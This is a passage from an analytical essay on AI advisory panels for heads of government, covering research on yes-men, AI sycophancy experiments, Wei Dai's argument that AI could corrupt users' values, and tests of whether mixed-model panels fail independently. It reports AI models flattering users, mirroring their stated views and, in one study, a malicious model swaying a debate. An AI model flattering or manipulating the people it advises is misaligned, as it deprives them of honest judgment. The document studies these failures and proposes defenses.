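Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up some incentive pay to get more honesty, and that the desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and a truthful report, so rewarding effort need not produce yes men. Such a contract may be hard to write for a political advisor whose reward is the leader's trust. For AI advisors, training replaces the contract. The thumbs-up ratings that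 OpenAI used in training GPT-4o rewarded answers that users liked, which is close to paying an official to agree.

A field experiment in China indicates that employees respond to such incentives. *Subjective Performance Evaluation Influence Activities and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2022) describes how researchers worked with two provincial governments to change how 3,785 junior civil servants in 788 townships were evaluated. Each civil servant had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly picked one as the evaluator. Some civil servants learned who it was at the start, others only at the end. Those who knew put effort into pleasing that supervisor. Keeping the evaluator's name secret discouraged this and improved the civil servants' work. The experiment studied efforts to win good evaluations in general, so it doesn't show how often civil servants changed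 their advice.

Advisors may slant their recommendations even when they want nearly the same things as the leader. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an advisor knows more than the leader about several projects. The two have the same preferences, except that the advisor gives no weight to what the leader would gain by rejecting every project. The advisor therefore leans toward projects that look better to the leader, even when another would be better for both. An official who thinks mobile clinics would work best might recommend closing the border because the minister is more likely to approve it. Giving AI advisors the leader's goals might not be enough to prevent this.

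### Loyal viziers

In their 2011 paper *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why a ruler might deliberately choose a less competent advisor. A competent advisor is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed, and therefore whether to join it.

Suppose three plots in ten would succeed with the vizier's help. The vizier gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 20 by joining one that fails. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones would lose 11 on average by joining, and so stays loyal. One who can tell them apart joins the three that will succeed. A ruler who fears a coup may therefore prefer the first vizier despite the worse advice. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin called this a "toy model" that is useful for showing roughly how things work but not for precise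 forecasts.

In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall but worse off if he does, so he cares even more about loyalty and less about competence. Better-informed subordinates then have no chance to stop a disastrous decision.

A ruler with AI advisors may still face this choice. Although a model can't inherit the throne, the people who run the system can join a plot. A ruler who worries about that may choose those people for loyalty, and they will decide which models and documents the panel uses.

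### Flattery of chief executives

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, measured flattery of real leaders. In 2001 they surveyed chief executives of American public companies with sales above $100 million. They analyzed 451 who stayed in the job for at least three more years, along with replies from 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with them. Many of these colleagues sat on boards or worked at other companies, and might have hoped for a recommendation to another board. Most were not the chief executive's subordinates.

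The survey asked the colleagues how often in the past year they had slightly exaggerated their praise of the chief executive's strategic insight, or claimed to share the chief executive's opinions when they did not fully agree. They admitted to an average of 3.64 exaggerated compliments, according to Social Science Space. In a preliminary interview, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for a turnaround. Better industry conditions might have caused it, the manager said, "but I didn't mention that".

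Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by taking chief executives' ratings of their own judgment and leadership and subtracting the ratings given by the executives' colleagues. They then followed changes in each company's strategy over two years, including its spending on research and advertising, its debt, and its range of products. Chief executives of higher social standing received more flattery. Those who received more flattery were more overconfident, and the overconfident ones were less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly. Roberto (2012) points out that flattery had no direct link with company performance, but did harm through the leader's self-confidence and failure to change course. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012) reports that flattered chief executives of struggling companies were also up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs.

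These are correlations, and the link between flattery and overconfidence may partly come from how the researchers measured them. A colleague who privately thinks little of a chief executive will give a low rating, which widens the gap that counts as overconfidence, and that colleague's compliments are more likely to count as exaggerated. Confident people may also attract flattery, though Park and colleagues checked their results against measures of earlier overconfidence and of narcissism. Their evidence that overconfident leaders stick with failing strategies is less vulnerable to the measurement problem, because it comes largely from company accounts and they adjusted for the colleagues' ratings.

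Park and colleagues' explanation of why flattery works is somewhat relevant to panels. People easily recognize flattery of others but are less suspicious of compliments to themselves. They also examine a message less critically if they have already heard it from someone else, especially when it reflects well on them. Both points come from earlier research, and Park and colleagues did not test whether the same praise from five colleagues had more effect than hearing it five times from one. If the explanation is right, a leader would be least likely to ask whether a panel's members are independent when they have all just praised the leader's plan.

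### Power and the use of advice

Other research suggests that power should make leaders harder to sway. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports a survey of 208 people about to start a business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. Participants rated their own power at work and their confidence in their judgment. An average of four coworkers per participant rated how open that person was to others' input. People with more power took slightly less advice, with a standardized coefficient of −0.12 after adjustment for gender, time spent working together and whether coworkers thought them good leaders. The unadjusted correlation was only −0.09 and could be due to chance. The participants were 28 years old on average and managed about seven people, so their responsibilities were much smaller than a head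 of government's.

A second study observed people using advice. Sixty-three students estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities, saw another student's estimates, and could then revise their own. The other student's figures were in fact the correct ones, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. See and colleagues measured the weight that each participant gave the advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

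The average weight participants gave to advice was 0.45. A minister who gave advice this weight and expected 400 cases, but whose advisor said 100, would settle on 265. The weight fell by about 0.06 for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how powerful participants felt in their relationships. Participants who felt powerful were more confident in their first answers, which seems to explain much of the difference. In two further experiments, participants who were made to feel more powerful again took less advice, and in the second their final answers were also less accurate.

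Powerful people may discount advice even when it comes from experts. In experiments by Tost et al. (2012), participants with low or ordinary levels of power gave more weight to experts than to novices, but those who felt powerful discounted both about equally, partly because they felt competitive toward their advisors. When the researchers made them feel cooperative instead, they again gave experts more weight. A leader might not see software as a rival, in which case power would lead them to discount AI advice less than human advice.

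As an exception, See and colleagues mention that powerful people are good at focusing on information that serves their goals, so they may sometimes use advice more readily than others do. A minister who wants to slow an epidemic and thinks a panel's forecasts help may pay close attention to them.

The findings on flattery and on power concern different kinds of advice, so they may not conflict: a leader could easily resist contradiction and still welcome confirmation. The tuition experiment measured how far people moved toward an answer that differed from their own. Its formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. Park et al. studied leaders whose colleagues agreed with them and praised their judgment.

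Such a leader would grow more confident on average just by asking for advice. Suppose the minister is 60% sure that closing the border would work and consults an advisor who is right 70% of the time. Support should raise the minister's confidence to 78%, and opposition should lower it to 39%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these average to 60%, the minister's starting confidence. If the minister accepts support but ignores opposition, the average rises to about 70%, even though the advisor is honest and independent.

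Powerful leaders may therefore resist a panel that opposes them but still be swayed by one that agrees with them. Researchers have not tested this with actual leaders, and the students in See and colleagues' study had one advisor, not a unanimous panel. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, unanimous opposition moved ordinary participants much more than a single advisor did, and it might move powerful people too. Krafton's chief executive behaved like the minister in the example when he rejected a colleague's warning and acted on ChatGPT's plan.

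## Experiments on flattering AI advice, and what they say about values

Leaders who resist contradiction may still welcome agreement. If their question reveals what they want to hear, even five unrelated models may all agree with them, because the leaders' own view influenced every answer.

### One opinion, many models

AI systems mostly flatter only after the user has stated an opinion, according to Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Alignment Without Understanding*. A courtier, by contrast, may praise a plan before the ruler has finished describing it. The paper is conceptual, but other researchers have measured how AI systems respond when a question includes an opinion.

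Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, with no user opinion, a correct one and an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate when the user's opinion was right and least accurate when it was wrong, though wrong opinions swayed larger models less. The wording also mattered. When the user wrote "we think the answer is" and gave a wrong answer, average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. Claiming expertise, or warning the model that the user would evaluate its response, made almost no difference compared with similar wordings. A minister's title may therefore sway a panel of AI advisors less than the minister's use of "we".

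Models also lean in the same direction as one another when they judge conduct. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged people in personal disputes when evaluating them independently and when replying to them. All seven changed their verdicts from "in the wrong" to "not in the wrong" more often than the reverse. With unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreeing to agreeing. They more often stopped taking a stance, which would still remove an objection from a panel.

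The experiment closest to a leader asking about policy is in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026). It tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, such as euthanasia, a wealth tax and the safety of vaccines. Another model played a user who was for, against or undecided, and talked with the assistant for five turns. An assistant counted as mirroring the user on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent. The median assistant did this on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion, and on 79% when the user argued a case without asking for one.

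These figures put a limit on how independent a mixed panel could have been. When the user argued, GPT-5.4 failed to mirror the user on 9 of the 38 topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 5, Qwen3.5 on 3, Mistral Large 3 on 4 and Llama 4 Maverick on 2. Even if no two of these assistants, each from a different developer, failed on the same topic, their failures would cover only 23 topics. On at least 15 topics, all five would have sided with the user whether the user was in favor or against.

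When the user asked for an opinion instead, Gemini mirrored the user on only 8 topics, so all five models could have done so on at most 8. Some models also resisted argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored an arguing user on only 3 topics, so a panel that included it could have mirrored that user unanimously on at most 3. A model judged all these conversations. Conceding a good argument is sometimes right, but a panel that concedes to both sides doesn't help a leader choose between them.

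No study appears to have directly measured how much a leader's stated view increases the correlation between different models' answers. Researchers would have to ask the same models the same questions with no stated view, with one view and with the opposite view, and count how often all the models agreed in each case. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) came closest in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They sent the same 60 messages, each stating which way a user was leaning on a decision, to 54 models from eight companies. Averaged across the messages, every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. The models therefore shared a tendency to favor the user's side, but they could have favored it on different messages, and Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments rather than final recommendations.

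Different models also yield to different kinds of pressure. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Llama model yielded most to emotional appeals, while a GPT model yielded most to claims of authority. A minister who pleads and one who invokes authority might therefore get different splits from the same panel. Persistence, however, makes agreement more likely. In *SPINE* (2026), every model tested abandoned correct positions more often as the conversation went on, though GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 did so least among the commercial models.

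Unrelated developers may produce the same leaning because they train models in similar ways. People's ratings contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but they are not the only cause of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed a small open model, SmolLM3, through its training. The model validated the user in 19% of its replies to advice questions before its developers trained it on example answers, and in 81% afterward. The next stage, training on preferences between answers, lowered the share to 76%.

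### What an echo is worth

When models lean toward the minister's view, each endorsement is weaker evidence, but still evidence. Suppose each of five models endorses the minister's stated view 90% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, and their answers are otherwise independent. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the view is right by 9/7. Five multiply them by about 3.5, which should raise an undecided minister's confidence from 50% to 78%. Five endorsements from independent advisors with 70% accuracy would have justified 98.6% confidence.

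An objection is much stronger evidence here than an endorsement. A model objects 10% of the time when the minister is right and 30% of the time when the minister is wrong, so one objection divides the odds that the plan is right by three. If four models endorse the plan and one objects, the probability that the plan is right falls to 48%, slightly below where the minister began. A lone dissent shows that the models don't all give a fixed answer, but they may still be flattering the minister, so here the minister should take the dissent as a warning about the plan.

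An error hidden in the folder is hard to find, but the minister knows, or can look up, what view the question expressed, and can use that to correct for flattery. This still requires some idea of how strongly the models lean toward that view, and people may not correct for it at all.

### Affirmation after personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often models affirm their users and how this affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Across three sets of material, they found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 3,027 requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had voted that the author was in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about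 harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

The gaps are probably percentage points rather than ratios, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a ratio to zero is undefined. The rate was zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts on which the community had ruled against the author, so a model that disagreed with the voters for any reason would have looked too lenient. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* adds that Reddit users are expected to be argumentative. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges, and *People prefer AI* also found a gap when it compared a model with ordinary people giving advice in live chats. In those chats, 87% of the AI advisors affirmed what the person meant to do, compared with 47% of the human advisors.

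Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or disapproving AI for eight rounds.

People who received affirmation rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

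Readers trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but this did not weaken these effects. A friendly tone made no difference either. The effect was stronger among people who considered the advisor objective. This should worry a leader who uses a panel, because a group of unconnected advisors is likely to look more objective than a single one, even when they all repeat the leader's opinion.

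None of the three experiments had a group that received neutral advice or no advice. They therefore measure the difference between the effects of approving and disapproving advice, but not the effect of either one alone. Some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral group hard to create. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared affirming with neutral AI in a study of 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. A single affirming conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

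### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty. The decisions included estimating a tax bill, investing money, choosing whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices, and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone or talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some of the chatbots had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

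The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the points it raised supported the participant's leaning, but it brought people's choices closer together. Without advice, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot's advice reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

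With the extra instruction, 77% of the chatbot's points supported the participant, and the reduction shrank to only 0.03 standard deviations. Sycophancy therefore pushed people toward their first leaning, but not enough to outweigh the rest of what the chatbot told them. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did. An overcommitted worker may have needed only one reminder that counting jobs get tedious. If so, a leader who reads five recommendations without the reasons could get the full push toward their first leaning, with little of the useful advice to offset it.

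Conlon and Schwardmann also measured whether decisions improved. On questions with a right answer, ordinary advice reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations and made people more certain. More sycophantic advice reduced errors by less, though not always reliably so, and raised certainty by more. On subjective decisions, nobody can say whether moving toward the middle was an improvement. If a generous person gives less after talking to a chatbot, for example, their choice is closer to other people's but not necessarily better.

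The donation study in *People prefer AI* used a single moral decision with real money. Some of its 572 participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who first talked to ChatGPT-5.5 chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who talked to nobody. These differences could all be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out an effect of a few pounds.

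When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 runs. In the conversations where it suggested an amount to users, it averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisors. The researchers think the model adapted its advice to each user's perspective. If other models do the same, five AI advisors with very different starting positions could all recommend the amount the user had in mind.

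### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues compared affirming advice with disapproving advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary advice with none. An advisor can leave people surer of themselves than a critic would, but still more open than they would be with no advice. The two studies agree about sycophancy, since in both, more affirmation kept people closer to the view it supported.

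The decisions also differed. A person describing a quarrel supplies all the facts, has a reputation to defend and may feel relieved to hear that no apology is needed. Someone estimating a tax bill has little pride at stake, and the chatbot may offer useful information. The minister's decision resembles both, because the models may offer useful information about how diseases spread, but a panel's approval also protects the minister's pride if the minister has already promised to close the border.

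Cheng and colleagues mostly asked how people felt about a conflict and what they intended to do, while the other two studies recorded choices, many of which affected real payments. People who say they are less willing to apologize may still apologize.

It is also unclear whether leaders would seek out the most flattering panel. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted affirming AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. People may like a fair amount of agreement, especially about their personal lives, but not always want more.

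### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose the minister closes the border after consulting a unanimous panel. The panel may have changed what the minister believes about the disease, what the minister cares about, or neither. The table lists four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | In the minister's case | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Changed factual belief | The minister now thinks closure would stop the outbreak | Conlon and Schwardmann tested accuracy, which improved slightly |
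| Changed choice | The minister closes a border that would have stayed open | Conlon and Schwardmann found movement away from first leanings; the donation study found no reliable change |
| Greater confidence | The minister makes the same choice with fewer doubts | Cheng and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann, both found an increase |
| Lasting change in values | Years later, the minister gives separated families less weight in other decisions too | None |

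People can also become more confident in a factual belief that is wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied this with a classic puzzle in which people try to find the rule behind triples of numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and sees only examples that fit the guess will never learn that any rising numbers fit the rule. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the study showed that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation in this puzzle.

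Feeling more in the right after a quarrel isn't a lasting change in values. Participants may have kept the same standards of decency and decided that their own behavior met them.

We can't tell from a choice alone whether advice changed someone's beliefs or their values. Let *p* be the chance that closing the border would stop the outbreak, *B* the importance the minister gives to stopping it, and *F* the importance the minister gives to the harm to families. The minister closes the border if *pB* is greater than *F*. Suppose *B* is 100, *F* is 50 and the minister thinks *p* is 40%, so the border stays open. A panel could get it closed by persuading the minister that *p* is 60%, or by lowering *F* to 30, because then even a 40% chance is enough.

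Researchers could tell these apart by stating the chance of success and asking the minister for the lowest chance at which he or she would close the border. They would have to ask again months later, with no advisors present and about cases the panel had never discussed. If the answer fell from 50% to 30%, the minister's priorities probably changed, though the minister might instead have learned that families suffer less than expected.

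A study with a single session would almost certainly miss a slow change. Suppose each weekly panel lowered the weight a leader gave to families by 0.5%. After two years, the weight would have fallen by about 41%. If people's initial weights have a standard deviation of 30% of the average, a study comparing two groups after one session would need about 56,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. But nobody has shown that small effects accumulate this way, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend across ten decisions in a session of about an hour.

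The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming AI had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over AI advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also a little less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), but were no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble.

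These results concern where people like to get advice, not what they think is good. A similar shift could still matter in a ministry, because a leader who came to find human staff tiring compared with the AI panel would have fewer chances to hear from someone with different priorities.

### The argument that AI could corrupt values

Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), argues that AI systems could damage people's values even while trying to serve them. Machine learning systems that work well on familiar data often fail on unfamiliar data or on inputs designed to fool them, and Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human judgments of value to be free of similar problems. For example, a minister's sense of fairness may work well for a dispute between two families but give almost arbitrary answers about a policy that divides a million people. This premise is an analogy,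 not an experimental finding, and unlike most classifiers, people can notice that a situation is strange, wait, and ask others about it.

Powerful AI would also have to put people in such situations. A post by Wei Dai suggests that it could give them power faster than they can mature morally, offer them temptations they have never had to resist, or produce moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of this post and a companion post applies the worry to anyone who suddenly gained a lot of power or could think much faster. Heads of government already have unusual power, so this premise is easier to imagine for them.

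An AI that looks for whatever its user would most approve of is in effect also searching for mistakes in the user's judgment, so it can do damage without anyone intending it. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, but the minister misjudges each by a random amount. The plan the minister likes most will seem, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With only two plans, the figure would be about 0.6. A wider search can find better plans when some really are better, but it also tends to select plans that the minister overrates by more.

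Finally, people can't easily notice the damage, because they judge their new values by those same values. A minister who no longer cares much about separated families will not feel that anything is missing. Colleagues and voters might notice, provided the minister still listens to them and the same systems have not changed them too.

Wei Dai's second problem is deliberate manipulation. A manipulator can check whether the target has started to behave as desired, which makes success easy to measure and improve on. Protecting the target is harder, because the protective system must distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest argument. Cutting the target off from everyone would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop the conversations through which people's values improve.

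Some safety researchers hope that people will correct their own moral mistakes once AI gives them the time and means to reflect. In *Morality is Scary*, a later AI Alignment Forum post, Wei Dai doubts that most people want to do this. In his view, much of morality is a competition for status in which people adopt whatever values win approval. If he is even partly right, an AI panel matters because it can supply approval that no real community has given.

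The sycophancy experiments give some support to the claim that AI systems find and repeat what their users like. They don't show that this changes users' values, and flattery might even prevent change. A panel of AI advisors that agrees with a minister about families repeats values the minister already has. The harm would be that the minister never hears the objection that would have changed those values.

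### What a unanimous panel would add

The ministry can probably use later case numbers to discover a mistake the advisors share about the disease, but not a shared habit of giving families too little weight. Families may protest, and the minister may feel regret, but both count against the decision only if the minister still thinks the families' suffering matters. A panel that is always wrong about values could be right about everything the ministry checks, which could lead the ministry to trust it more on the questions it gets wrong.

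Unanimity also hides the choice the minister has to make. When five advisors recommend closure without mentioning the trade-off between families and hospitals, the minister may think the facts have settled it. If the advisors disagreed about which to put first, the minister would have to decide between them and could later be asked why. The advisors might agree on the forecast and also share an unstated assumption about its moral importance, and their agreement on the forecast would lend authority to that assumption.

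Simulated stakeholders could also mislead the minister about consent. Suppose a persona of a mother on the far side of the border tells the minister that she understands and accepts the closure. No real person has consented, and even a perfect simulation would only predict what a real mother would say if asked. A real mother would have to give her consent herself, and she could refuse it, attach conditions or withdraw it. A minister who had heard twenty simulated parents accept the closure might feel that the affected people had been heard and see less need to visit them.

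Repeated consultation could strengthen these effects. Seo and colleagues found that how confidently users state an opinion is among the strongest influences on whether models follow it. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, likewise told AP that models become more sycophantic as users become more emphatic. A minister who leaves one unanimous panel more confident may therefore put the next question more firmly and get firmer agreement. There is some evidence for each step, but nobody has tracked leaders through repeated consultations to see whether the full cycle occurs.

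### Reflection or corruption

A panel might instead help leaders think more carefully about what they value. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on both moral and other decisions, apparently by mentioning things they had overlooked. Yao found that personas can broaden the range of considerations, and even a poor simulation of a separated mother might remind the minister of mothers in that position. The disapproving AI in Cheng and colleagues' experiments left people more willing to apologize than the affirming one did. Many leaders have no human advisor who would dare tell them they owe someone an apology.

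Suppose after two years with a panel, the minister gives less weight to separated families and more to people with weak immune systems. The minister may have absorbed the models' leanings, or may have learned about patients who never had a lobby and corrected an old bias. The minister would give the same answers to a questionnaire in either case.

Asking the minister doesn't settle whether their values were corrupted or improved, because people tend to approve of their current values in either case. The minister's earlier self is no better a judge. Someone raised to despise a minority, for example, might have been horrified to learn they would one day marry into it. A rule that treated every change from a person's starting values as damage would forbid moral progress as well as manipulation.

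The process that led to the change gives better evidence. The minister's staff could present the same case to the panel twice, saying once that the minister leans toward closure and once that the minister leans against it. If the panel called the moral arguments for closure decisive the first time and those against it decisive the second, its support came from the minister's leaning and gave no independent reason to change or keep any value. The staff could find this out without deciding how much weight families deserve.

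A panel can pass this test and still corrupt the minister's values. If one developer's training or an aide's instruction made every advisor give families less weight, whatever the minister said, the answers would still be consistent. To detect this, the minister would need to hear from people outside the system, including some of the families. But the minister would judge their arguments with values that the panel might already have changed.

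## Tests of model diversity and other defenses

A ministry could try to prevent simulated unanimity by requiring every panel to combine different models. The simplest rule would set a minimum number of developers. Auditors could easily check this, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. A stricter rule could require different training data, but developers seldom publish enough about their data for outsiders to check. The rule could also cover the instructions and documents that the advisors receive, which the ministry can inspect because it supplies them. For models that work as agents, Tieman and Markou argue for comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools.

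### Measuring compliance

Tieman and Markou's compression measure would suit an auditor because it needs only the models' written answers. They sorted pairs of models by how much the models' texts differed, and scored shared failures on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. A rule that allowed only very different pairs might halve the excess of shared failures, but not remove it. Sorting pairs by differences in meaning instead would not help, since the scores were then 0.141 and 0.139. A vendor might also pass the compression test by changing a model's style without changing its judgment.

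Questions with known answers give more direct evidence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. They calculated how much of the possible benefit of a majority vote a group of programs achieved:

effectiveness = (V − A) / (I − A)

Here *V* is how often the vote is right, *A* is how often the individual programs are right on average, and *I* is how often the vote would be right if the programs' mistakes were independent. Groups of three programs scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44, while groups from a single model scored below 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

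Suppose the minister's five advisors are each right 70% of the time. Their majority would be right 83.7% of the time if they were independent, but only 76% of the time with an effectiveness of 0.44. A rule could set a minimum effectiveness, provided the ministry had enough past questions similar to its current ones and with known answers.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers had tried a similar defense decades earlier, when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, ran all the versions at once and combined their outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not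 discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

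Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of the two. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the program by the student with the most experience of real-time systems. Knight and Leveson had corrected the specification after an earlier project and did not think it caused the faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

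The minister's advisors could fail in the same way. If a clinic near the border starts testing more people, reported cases will jump even if infections do not. Models from five developers might all miss this, even if they were trained on different data, because it is easy to overlook.

Knight and Leveson warned that they had studied only one small application. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

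Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment by having 23 AI models each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. In 429 of a million cases, at least two of these programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many shared a mistake about circles, which appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools.

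Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which two better programs can always outvote. Voting did much less to correct mistakes that the programs shared. The single program at the 95th percentile failed 429 times, and the group of three at the 95th percentile failed 419 times. A mixed panel may likewise protect the minister from one bad advisor but not from an error that most of the advisors make.

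### Mixed panels against single models

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) had 80 teams of three different small open models answer test questions in two ways. The models either debated for three rounds or gave nine separate answers in total, with the most common one winning. Debate was right 88.4% of the time and separate voting 89.4%. In comparisons using copies of a single model, debate took 1.6 times as long as separate voting and processed 3.4 times as much text.

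Mixing models sometimes helped a great deal. In 19 cases on knowledge questions, debate raised the score of a team of weak or middling models at least ten percentage points above that of its best member. Separate voting produced a larger average gain in those cases, 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for debate. Mixed teams also corrected themselves more often, overturning 63.7% of initial majorities that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

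A team's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were. Teams of three strong models were right 93.7% of the time, compared with 75.6% for teams of three weak ones. A rule that made a ministry replace a strong model with a weak one for variety could therefore do more harm than good.

Personas are a poor way to meet a diversity requirement. When Ferreira and colleagues gave three copies of a model nearly identical personas, accuracy fell by 4.2 to 7.3 points on three tests. Very different personas recovered only part of the loss. The loss was smaller for more capable models, so it may be slight for the best current ones.

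Other comparisons also gave mixed results. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debates between different models mostly scored between the worst and the best single-model debates. *PACE* (2026) reexamines a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues, who randomly assigned each turn in a debate to GPT-4o-mini or a Llama model. The mixture beat the average of the two single-model versions under all four debate methods they tried, and beat the better version under three. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare the mixture with repeated sampling that used the same amount of computation, so the gain may not have been worth the extra computation.

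A mixed panel may do well because of one strong member, so *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) recommends comparing the panel with that member on its own. It also reports that if the strong member turns hostile, its influence can make the group perform worse than a single-model debate. When five models advising a minister agree after a discussion, four of them may have adopted the answer of one persuasive model.

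Diversity can help when only one advisor is malicious. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) describes panels that included a malicious model from the same family as the honest ones. In every setting tested, replacing one honest model with an honest model from another family improved the result. This is more encouraging if an attacker has tampered with one of the minister's advisors than if an aide controls all five.

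### What a diversity rule leaves in place

Suppose the minister now has models from five developers. They will still agree if the border question is easy, and the minister should not want a rule to prevent that. But if one developer's training exaggerates how fast the disease spreads, models from the other four may disagree, so using several developers helps with some shared errors.

But all five still read the same folder, where the case count is ten times too high. The ministry would also have to apply the rule to documents, for example by having two teams collect evidence from different sources.

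All five models also read the decision-maker's statement, "I mean to close the border on Friday." In the Brazilian test, some models resisted the user's view much better than others, so the ministry would gain more by choosing resistant models than by adding models from more developers.

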